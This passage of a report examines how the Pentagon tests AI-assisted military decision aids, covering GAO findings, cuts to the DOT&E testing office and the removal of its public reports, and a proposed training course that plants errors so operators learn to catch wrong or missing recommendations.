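GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) supports part of the developers' case. GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models, and getting user feedback throughout. The policies for buying software and urgently needed equipment included some of these practices, but those for major programmes and the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding, largely did not. Most spending on weapon systems goes through major programmes and the middle tier.

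A decision aid may face different testing rules depending on whether the Pentagon buys it as software or as part of a larger system. GAO wants test plans to specify how testers will keep collecting user feedback. This should improve displays and workflows, because officers can tell when these slow them down. But officers can't report errors they didn't notice, so tests also need deliberately planted errors.

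The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In an August 2026 letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Democratic lawmakers wrote that the Pentagon and the services had not yet addressed any of the recommendations (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

By then the Pentagon had also cut the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which checks whether the services test properly. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. The services run their own tests, while DOT&E approves test plans for major programmes and reports to Congress. William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that programme managers and builders may not say whether something was tested correctly.

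In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff to 30 and end its contractor support. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) puts the starting figure at 126 authorised posts, though the posts in the table published with GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) total 89. By January 2026 the number had recovered to 45. The land warfare team, which is most likely to cover an Army system such as NGC2, had shrunk from 19 posts to five.

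DOT&E oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. It dropped some because they had finished testing, been cancelled or merged with other programmes, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. It is unclear whether Maven or NGC2 is among the 173. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts, and its staff worried that the services could use the middle-tier route to avoid testing requirements. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

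Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. He said of his wider changes to weapons buying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some force, because troops can't use an aid until its test report is finished. GAO found that the cuts raised the risk of systems reaching troops with undocumented faults. It did not report a confirmed case, but an office with fewer testers is also less likely to find one.

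*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that DOT&E removed all its public reports from its website, so the public can now see less of what the office finds. According to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة.. مخاوف من إخفاء العيوب؟*, the Pentagon's explanation is that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into a map of American weaknesses. That is a real risk, although critics pointed out that some direct links to the reports still worked. Removing the reports also makes it harder for allies and researchers to notice when a fault returns in a later year.

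Congress has pushed back by requiring the Pentagon, in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. In June 2026 the office was studying how its workload compared with its staff. Allies who buy American decision aids may now have to do more testing themselves if they relied on DOT&E's scrutiny.

### What operators should practise

A course based on the laboratory and combat evidence would spend less time on the software's menus and more on judgement. Trainees would first identify vehicles, check a fuel plan or compare courses of action without the aid, because people are best at correcting software on tasks they can do themselves. Once they start using the aid, they should sometimes write down their own answer before seeing its recommendation.

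Instructors would then plant errors. These should include both wrong recommendations and omissions, such as a missed vehicle or an outdated record with no warning. Trainees should learn soon afterwards which errors they missed and what would have revealed them.

A trainee's score has to include the good advice they reject as well as the errors they catch. Suppose ten recommendations in 100 are wrong. An officer who rejects half of all the recommendations at random will catch about five errors but also reject about 45 good recommendations. A course that counted only caught errors would give that officer the same score as one who caught five errors and rejected two good recommendations.

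Whole staffs need practice too. They should work at least one shift with the aid switched off and another with a third of its reports missing, since people notice missing reports less readily than a dead screen. A multinational staff should handle a case in which one ally can't see a vital report. If the aid uses a language model, officers should ask it for the same plan several times and compare the answers. They should also trace three matching reports back to their origins, in case all three came from a single source.

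Commanders may worry that so many planted errors will teach officers to distrust a useful tool. To limit this risk, most of the aid's advice should stay correct, as in exercises with seeded errors, and instructors should tell trainees afterwards how accurate the aid actually is, if that has been measured. Officers would also need a short refresher after a major update, because they may have learned to look for errors that the new version no longer makes and may miss new ones.

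A staff college could use the randomised trial suggested earlier to test whether any of this works. With 30 officers in each half of the class and ten seeded errors per officer, each half would produce 300 trials. If the correlation between one officer's results were 0.2, those 300 would be equivalent to about 107 independent trials. The college would then have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to about 31% in the share of errors that officers accept. It could test both halves again six months later, on a newer version of the aid, to see whether the habit had lasted.
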